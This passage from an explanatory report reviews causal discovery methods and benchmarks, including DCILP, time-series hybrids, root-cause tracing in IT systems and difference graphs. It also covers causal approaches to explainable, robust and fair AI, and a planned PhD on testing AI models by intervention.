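The best results are on MUNIN, a network of 1,041 variables from a medical expert system for diagnosing neuromuscular disorders. On this network, DCILP-dagma was about 270 times faster than DAGMA and about as accurate. The graph is real, but Dong and colleagues generated the data from linear equations with random weights, so the test doesn't show that DCILP can learn from patients' records.

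They also report a hundredfold speed-up over DAGMA on synthetic graphs of 400 or more variables, but the running times in their tables give a speed-up of 4 to 31 times. DCILP finished sooner but didn't necessarily do less computation, because it used up to 400 processor cores while DAGMA used one. If all 400 had been busy throughout the sparse test, DCILP would have used about 30 hours of processor time, against 2.4 for DAGMA.

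Another limit is that the tested version of DCILP assumes linear relations. If a true connection is missing from the estimated blankets, the later phases cannot restore it, although they can often remove a false one. The final graph may also contain cycles, because the constraints exclude only cycles of two variables. When several solutions are equally good, DCILP picks the one closest to being acyclic. Users could add a constraint against each longer cycle they find, but Dong and colleagues don't know how many rounds that would take.

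### Are simulated benchmarks too easy?

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald warned in 2021 that simulated benchmarks for causal discovery may be easy to game. In a chain X → Y → Z where each variable is its cause plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning. Sorting doesn't help with real data, because variance depends on the units, and switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000.

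This matters for DAGMA's near-perfect scores. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GES is less sensitive to the problem than DAGMA, and they repeated some tests with noise of unequal variance, where DCILP-ges held up much better than DAGMA. These tests only partly address the problem, because they concern only one version of DCILP and because unequal noise weakens the link between variance and causal order without necessarily removing it. Rescaling every variable to the same variance would be a more direct test.

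A method's accuracy can depend heavily on whether variance rises along the causal order. In *Causal Discovery from Time Series with Hybrids of Constraint-Based and Noise-Based Algorithms* (2023), another paper on the project's list, Bystrova, Arbel and colleagues compared Dynotears, a version of NOTEARS for time series, with other algorithms. In their simulations, variance did not rise in this way, and Dynotears found almost no correct arrows.

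The choice of test graphs can also determine which method is more accurate. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared two algorithms on data with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise. In theory, FLOP, a score-based method, recovers only the equivalence class, while DirectLiNGAM, a noise-based method, can recover every direction. FLOP was still more accurate on random graphs, because their equivalence classes were small and left few directions open. On chains without colliders, each class contained 50 graphs, so FLOP had to guess the directions and DirectLiNGAM was more accurate. A benchmark of only random graphs would have missed this reversal. DCILP's synthetic tests use only random graphs, so MUNIN's structure is a useful addition.

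### Combining two families for time series

A cause cannot come after its effect, so only arrows within the same time step still need a direction. Bystrova and colleagues combine noise-based and constraint-based methods in two orders to learn the graph. NBCB uses the noise to put the variables of each time step in causal order, draws every arrow that this order allows, and then removes the unnecessary ones with independence tests. CBNB first finds the connections with independence tests, then uses the noise to orient those within a time step.

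The order affects which results remain correct when an assumption fails. If the noise is normally distributed and carries no information about direction, CBNB still finds the right connections, provided its independence tests make no errors. If effects cancel out, NBCB may miss arrows or add false ones, but it doesn't reverse any as long as it has the correct causal order.

Bystrova and colleagues tested the hybrids on simulated systems of four time series with 1,000 time steps. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect result. PCMCI+ is a constraint-based method and VarLiNGAM a noise-based one:

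| Simulated data | PCMCI+ | VarLiNGAM | NBCB | CBNB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normal noise | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Normal noise | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Non-normal noise, cancelling effects | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Normal noise, cancelling effects | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The hybrids are rarely the best choice if the user knows which assumptions hold. Otherwise, they can limit the harm from choosing the wrong method, although in the second row they did little or no better than the weaker of the two original methods.

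The methods did much worse on more realistic data. In a simulated food web, the best score was 0.47 with five species and 0.28 with ten. EasyVista, a company that monitors IT systems, provided real data from web servers and antivirus software, with 10 and 13 time series respectively. The best scores were 0.42 and 0.38, measured against graphs drawn by the company's experts. The versions of the hybrids that learn an extended summary graph, without exact delays, mostly did better on these data than those that also estimate the delays. Bystrova and colleagues suggest that the delays vary over time. If so, coarse graphs are easier for algorithms to learn as well as for experts to draw.

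All these methods assume there are no hidden common causes. In a talk at CAUSALI-T-AI's March 2026 workshop, Irène Balelli of Inria applied voting among several algorithms to genetic changes in lung cancer. Voting may reduce errors specific to one algorithm, but it will not reliably correct an error that all the algorithms share.

### Tracing faults in IT systems

A learned graph need not be perfect to be useful, and finding the source of a computer fault is a good test. One overloaded database can set off alarms all over a system, and engineers want to know which alarm to deal with first. Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fly Detection of Root Causes from Observed Data*, reduce each measurement to a yes or no, depending on whether it is above its alarm threshold. In their model, an alarm at Y follows this rule:

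alarm at Y = (earlier alarm at a cause of Y AND Y is not immune) OR outside fault at Y

A *root cause* is a variable with a fault that comes from outside the system. The method, T-RCA, learns a summary graph of the alarms from historical data. When an incident occurs, it keeps only the variables with alarms and looks for those not caused by any of the others. Nothing in the system can explain their alarms, so they must be root causes. If several variables cause each other in a cycle that no other alarm leads into, T-RCA picks the one whose alarm came first. Unlike several competing methods, it does not have to learn a new graph during each incident.

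Zan and colleagues prove that T-RCA finds exactly the true root causes if the graph is correct and the model's assumptions hold. One assumption is that no root cause lies downstream of another along an unbroken chain of alarms. If the database and the web server it feeds fail independently, T-RCA identifies only the database as a root cause. An extended version handles this case by having an engineer repair the database and then running T-RCA again on the remaining alarms.

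In simulations that followed the model, T-RCA did better than every method it was compared with. When the faults instead changed the strength of causal effects, the competing method EasyRCA did better, even though it also had to learn its graph from data. The real test used eight time series from one EasyVista system, with more than 40,000 historical time points. T-RCA found both expected root causes and had an F1 score of about 0.8, which is equivalent to raising one false alarm. EasyRCA did about as well once it had enough data from the incident, but it needed the experts' graph. The result is encouraging, but one system with two known causes is weak evidence of how often T-RCA would be right elsewhere.

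### Comparing two populations

Sometimes researchers care less about the whole causal graph than about how it differs between two groups, such as patients who respond to a drug and patients who don't. A *difference graph* has an arrow from X to Y only if the direct effect of X on Y differs between the groups. A missing arrow means the effect is the same in both groups, though it may not be zero.

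The remaining paper on CAUSALI-T-AI's list, a 2024 workshop paper by Bystrova, Devijver and three others, proposes an "Implicit Difference Inference algorithm" for learning such graphs. According to Charles Assaad's *Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (2024), the algorithm finds an equivalence class rather than a single graph. Bystrova and Devijver returned to the problem in *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (June 2026), which explains why comparing correlations is not enough. Take Y = X + bZ + noise, where X, Z and the noise are independent and have variance 1. If b is 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the correlation between X and Y is 0.58 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, although X has the same effect in both. The coefficient from regressing Y on X is 1 in both groups.

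Their algorithm, LDiffPC, therefore compares regression coefficients. It starts with every pair of variables connected and deletes a connection if, for some set of control variables, the coefficient is the same in both groups. It then uses the PC algorithm's rules to find the directions of some connections. The regression has to predict the effect from the cause, so an analyst who doesn't know the direction has to try both. In the example, regressing X on Y gives a coefficient of 1/3 in one group and 1/6 in the other.

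LDiffPC learns the difference directly, so it can keep a connection that learning two graphs and subtracting one from the other may miss. An ordinary independence test may not detect the connection if the effects along two paths cancel out in one group but not in the other. However, LDiffPC assumes its own version of faithfulness, linear effects, no hidden common causes and a causal order that both groups share.

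LDiffPC is also slow because it may have to try every possible set of controls, which for 20 variables means up to 262,144 sets per pair. The PC algorithm saves time by controlling only for variables that are still connected to the pair it is testing. Bystrova and Devijver show that this shortcut can fail for difference graphs, because a necessary control variable may have the same effects in both groups and so have lost its connections. *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs* (2018), by Wang and colleagues, presents an earlier algorithm that also compares regression coefficients but controls only for variables that a preliminary step has marked as changed. Bystrova and Devijver prove in their main text that LDiffPC is correct when its tests make no errors, but the main text contains no experiments, so how well the algorithm works on real samples is still unknown.

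## Causality as a route to explainable, robust and fair AI

Causal graphs help people estimate effects or trace faults. Many researchers also expect them to improve AI itself. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue that causal methods can make AI systems more explainable, robust and fair at the same time. According to MIAI, the Grenoble chair in causality also hopes these methods will make AI more robust and interpretable.

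The consortium has published little on robustness to changed conditions, fairness or explaining AI models, and none of the six papers on CAUSALI-T-AI's list is about any of these. Most of the evidence comes from other groups, some of whose members have spoken at the project's events.

### Explaining what would change an output

Suppose a bank's program scores loan applicants on their savings alone, at one point per 1,000 euros. Applicants have 500 euros more in savings for every extra 1,000 euros of salary. A rejected applicant asks whether a higher salary would have helped.

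An importance score that varies one input while holding the others fixed gives salary no weight, because the program never uses it, while a score based on correlation gives salary a lot. The applicant can't get an answer from either, because the answer depends on why salary and savings go together. If salary causes savings, a raise of 10,000 euros adds 5,000 euros to savings and five points to the applicant's score. If salary and savings go together only because older people have more of both, the raise changes neither savings nor the score. Without data on age, the two cases can look identical.

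In an abstract for CAUSALI-T-AI's March 2026 workshop, Qingyuan Zhao of Cambridge writes that existing tools for explaining complex models are "associational rather than causal". He and his co-authors build on global sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in an output among the inputs but assumes the inputs are independent. Their "counterfactual explainability" also covers inputs that affect one another, provided a causal graph describes how.

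A wrong causal graph gives a wrong explanation, and learned graphs contain many errors. Leite and Audrey Poinsot, both then at Saclay, studied this problem for programs that generate data from a causal graph. According to the abstracts in MAS 2024's *Causalité*, they looked for the exact conditions under which a graph still guarantees correct answers about interventions and counterfactuals.

However, part of the applicant's question can be answered without a causal graph. Anyone who can run the bank's program can change an input and see how the output changes. Researchers do the same inside neural networks by switching off or replacing internal components. These are real experiments, so confounding is much less of a problem. A causal graph is needed when the explanation has to cover what the applicant could do in the real world, such as asking for a raise.

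### Robustness to new conditions

A program trained in one hospital often does worse in another. The causal remedy is to predict an outcome Y from its direct causes. If the mechanism that produces Y from these causes is the same in both hospitals, P(Y | causes) is the same too, even if every other correlation changes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) state formally that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the features, provided the features include all the direct causes of Y.

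An equation from *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), shows what this protection costs. With simpler numbers and an invented hospital, it becomes:

Y = X + sR + noise

Y measures how ill a patient will be, and X is one of its causes. R is +1 if the hospital used its portable scanner and −1 if it used the fixed one. The choice of scanner doesn't affect health, but in the training hospital the sickest patients get the portable one, so s is 1. In a hospital that keeps the portable scanner for mild cases, s is −1. X, R and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

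With enough data, a program trained on both features learns to predict X + R, and a program restricted to the cause predicts X. Their mean squared errors in a new hospital are (1 − s)² + 1 and s² + 1:

| s in the new hospital | Both features | Cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (full reversal) | 5 | 2 |

The cause-only program matches the other program's accuracy only once the correlation has lost half its strength. Under a milder shift, the scanner still provides useful information about how ill the patient is, so ignoring it reduces accuracy. The cause-only program protects against shifts as severe as the one in the bottom row.

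Nastl and Hardt tested whether using causal features makes predictions more reliable in new settings, on 16 real tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they chose the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, plus a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were arguably causal. In all 16 tasks, programs that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, in both new and familiar settings. Adding *effects* of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, also helped.

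Methods designed to find invariant relations did no better. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for a representation of the data from which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to test it, IRM and similar methods typically performed about as well as ordinary training on the causal or arguably causal features, and worse than ordinary training on all features.

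Machlanski and colleagues reply that the tests did not contain the kind of shift that causal predictors guard against. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between settings. Many of the non-causal features were stable. Either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly argue that a benchmark is a useful test only if its misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new setting.

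This defends the theory better than the practice. A hospital that buys a program seldom knows which correlations will reverse, and if 16 ordinary datasets contain no shift large enough to favour the causal predictor, such shifts may be uncommon. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) also points to hidden confounding, and proves that good prediction then requires relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. Extra features help because they are proxies for unmeasured variables, as the scanner is for severity.

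Some newer evidence favours causal methods. *CAFE*, a 2026 paper, presents a system that builds new features from a table's columns, guided by an approximate causal graph, without discarding everything that isn't a cause. *CAFE* reports that the system lost three to four times less performance than the strongest correlation-based systems when the inputs shifted but the mechanisms stayed the same, although that test suits a causal method by construction. On real US census data, the system kept 91 to 95% of its performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. One rival did worse than a program using the original columns in two of these three shifts.

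The Grenoble chair also planned to study whether a Markov blanket or the Lasso gives more robust predictions. The Lasso is a standard regression method that drops features of little predictive value. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this question with 3,450 simulated tasks. Restricting the features to the true blanket cut the median prediction error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every feature, but by only 2% for the Lasso, which had already dropped most of the useless ones. Blankets estimated from data rarely gave better predictions than the full set of features, partly because missing a useful feature increases the error more than keeping a useless one.

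Wan and colleagues used the same causal model for training and testing, so they didn't test robustness. In theory, the blanket's robustness is limited because it includes the effects of Y, and their relation to Y can change from one setting to the next. In the abstract of a September 2025 talk listed by CAUSALI-T-AI, Jonas Peters, who helped found the invariance approach, calls prediction under such changes "mainly an unsolved problem".

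### Counterfactual fairness

A program that never sees an applicant's sex can still put women at a disadvantage, through other features that sex affects. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed a test called *counterfactual fairness*. A prediction Ŷ is fair to a person with protected attribute A = a and other features X = x if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

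P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ refers to the case where A had been a′ from the start, with all the consequences that would have had for the person's other features. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, with the same history up to that point.

Suppose that a program recommends a salary of 20,000 euros plus 1,500 for each year of experience. Women in the firm average 10 years of experience and men 12, because women take more career breaks. The structural equation is

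experience = 10 + 2 × (1 if a man, 0 if a woman) + U

where U stands for everything else about the person. For a woman with 12 years of experience, U must be 2. Had she been a man with the same U, she would have had 14 years. The program recommends 38,000 euros for her and 41,000 for her male counterpart, so it fails the test. An auditor who changed only her sex and left her experience at 12 years would find no difference at all.

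The employer may reply that experience is a good reason to pay someone more. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) discuss a similar case from American maternity wards in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*. If Black mothers have less surgery during childbirth because their babies tend to be smaller, the difference is not in itself discrimination. A causal graph can show the route by which sex or race affects a decision, but people have to judge whether that route is acceptable.

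### Sequential transport and the disputed graph

The calculation above needs an equation for experience, and in practice nobody has one. *Sequential transport*, which Agathe Fernandes Machado presented at the project's October 2025 seminar, uses ranks instead. It takes the features in causal order, causes before effects. For the first feature, it finds the person's rank in her own group and gives her counterpart the value with the same rank in the other group:

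T(x) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x))

F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of the feature in the two groups. If experience is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 years among women and 3 among men, the woman is one standard deviation above the women's average. Her counterpart is one standard deviation above the men's average, at 15 years, with a recommended salary of 42,500 euros.

For each later feature, the method compares people who match on the causes of that feature. If job grade depends on experience, it finds how the woman's grade ranks among women with 12 years of experience, then gives her male counterpart the grade with the same rank among men with 15. The method assumes that ranks stay constant, so a woman with unusually long experience would also have had unusually long experience as a man. No data can confirm this, because nobody can observe her as both.

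Fernandes Machado and colleagues applied the method to a program that predicts whether American law students' first-year grades will be above the median. When they replaced Black students with their White counterparts, the predicted probability rose by 37 percentage points on average if the program used race, and by 18 if it didn't. Leaving race out removed only about half of the gap. Two other methods gave almost the same averages, although one uses no causal graph, so the graph made little difference here.

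The choice of causal graph matters more for individuals. In a simulated example, a person has a score of 18%. The counterpart's score is 61% if the first of two features causes the second, and 56% if the second causes the first. The program looks unfair either way, but the choice of graph can also reverse the verdict. An analyst who believes that the gap in experience arose only from which records the firm happened to keep would draw no arrow from sex to experience, leave the woman's experience at 12 years, and find the salary program fair. In her abstract for the March 2026 workshop, Fernandes Machado warns that uncertainty about the graph may lead to "unethical fairwashing".

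One defence is to repeat the audit for every plausible graph and trust only a verdict that holds for all of them. The project's work on coarse graphs follows the same principle, though none of its listed papers applies it to fairness. A newer paper, *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), helps with deciding which routes are acceptable. It divides a gap into the direct effect of the protected attribute and the effects that pass through other features, and tests this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Sequential transport is not a result of CAUSALI-T-AI, since the 2024 paper acknowledges only other funders.

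### Can causality reconcile these goals?

Making a program fairer or more private often makes it less accurate. In *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts* (2026), a newer version of their argument, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues attribute such trade-offs to conflicting demands for stability. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, robustness requires them to remain good in a new environment, and privacy requires the program to hardly change when one person's record is removed from the training data. A program can improve its accuracy on familiar data by using any correlation that helps it predict. With a causal graph, designers can block particular paths of influence and leave the others open.

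Their simulation predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age has a legitimate effect on the outcome through laboratory results, but they treat its direct effect and its effect through the type of insurance as unfair. A fairness method that didn't use the causal graph weakened both the legitimate and unfair effects, and was less accurate as a result. A program that used the graph was the best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another program, which used partial causal knowledge and data from several hospitals, did better than that one in a hospital whose data neither program had used.

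The design of the simulation partly determined this result. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations, supplied the true graph and measured explainability by how much of the variation in predictions came from causally justified features. They call the simulation a proof of concept and accept that causality cannot settle disagreements about values or remove every conflict between privacy and usefulness.

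Nastl and Hardt wrote before either version appeared, but their results are the strongest evidence against the robustness part of the case. They conclude that the "burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to find real datasets on which these techniques succeed. Poinsot and colleagues (2025), who support causal methods, acknowledge in *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments* that current tests cannot establish whether the methods are reliable, but they consider simulations essential and want better ones. Researchers can use simulations to find the conditions under which a method works, but they need real data to find out how often those conditions occur.

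AI systems may also learn causal structure without anyone drawing a graph. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that is robust across enough environments must have learned a causal model. Binkyte and colleagues respond that nobody can guarantee or control this process. The theorem supports a link between causality and robustness, but it weakens the case for building the graph in by hand.

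### Learning the causes themselves

Causal representation learning, the project's second research direction, looks for hidden causes in raw data such as images. Observational data are not enough for this in general. Suppose that two hidden causes, Z₁ and Z₂, determine every pixel of an image, and that they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now define

W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

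These are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and a program can reconstruct the image from them equally well. No number of images can show which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2019.

An experiment can distinguish between the two pairs. If it raises the variance of Z₁ from 1 to 4 and leaves Z₂ unchanged, Z₁ and Z₂ remain independent, but W₁ and W₂ now have a covariance of 1.5. A researcher who knows that the experiment changed only one cause can therefore rule out W₁ and W₂. Data from several hospitals or years can serve the same purpose if only some of the causes differ between them. But Binkyte and colleagues warn that if all the environments share the same confounding, a program may learn a stable but spurious correlation.

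Preben Ness, who surveyed "causal neural networks" for the March 2026 workshop, notes in his abstract that recovering the full causal model from observations alone is provably impossible. Engineers have nevertheless built many of these networks, which borrow ideas from causality without recovering the full model.

In its proposal, the Grenoble chair plans to work with "interpretable meta-variables", because methods that compress many variables into a few usually produce ones that nobody can interpret. An example would be "kidney function", which summarizes several blood tests. The idea resembles the hand-made groups of Cluster-DAGs. However, a variable can be easy to interpret and still be a poor choice of cause. Doctors understand total cholesterol, but the effect of raising it depends on which type of cholesterol rises, so "set total cholesterol to 200" is not a well-defined intervention.

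Clausel has worked on hidden causes in time series. Some methods use moments, such as means and variances, to find hidden causal structure in linear data. In a talk at MAS 2024, a French conference, she extended these methods with the *signature*, which summarizes a whole time series the way moments summarize a single variable.

### A plan to test AI models by intervention

Clausel and Devijver's newest plan avoids much of this difficulty, because an evaluator can intervene on an AI model directly. *PhD in Causal Inference at Université Lorraine*, a 2026 advertisement on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, offers a doctoral position in Nancy and lists them both as contacts. The student would develop ways to test the robustness of AI models through controlled changes instead of fixed benchmarks, and look for mechanisms that stay stable when the context shifts. The work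 would contribute to an open-source library and a platform called INESIA-DoE Lab. The platform's name suggests a link with INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security.

"DoE" stands for design of experiments, the branch of statistics that studies how to learn as much as possible from few trials. An evaluator who wants to know how seven yes-or-no changes to a question affect a model's answers could try all 128 combinations. A classic design estimates the average effect of each change from only eight, provided that the changes don't strengthen or weaken one another's effects. That condition may often fail for language models, and the evaluator would then need more trials. The plan also includes changing a model's data or architecture to see how a local disturbance spreads into larger errors.

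The advertisement names no funder, so it is not clear whether CAUSALI-T-AI or another grant would pay for the work.
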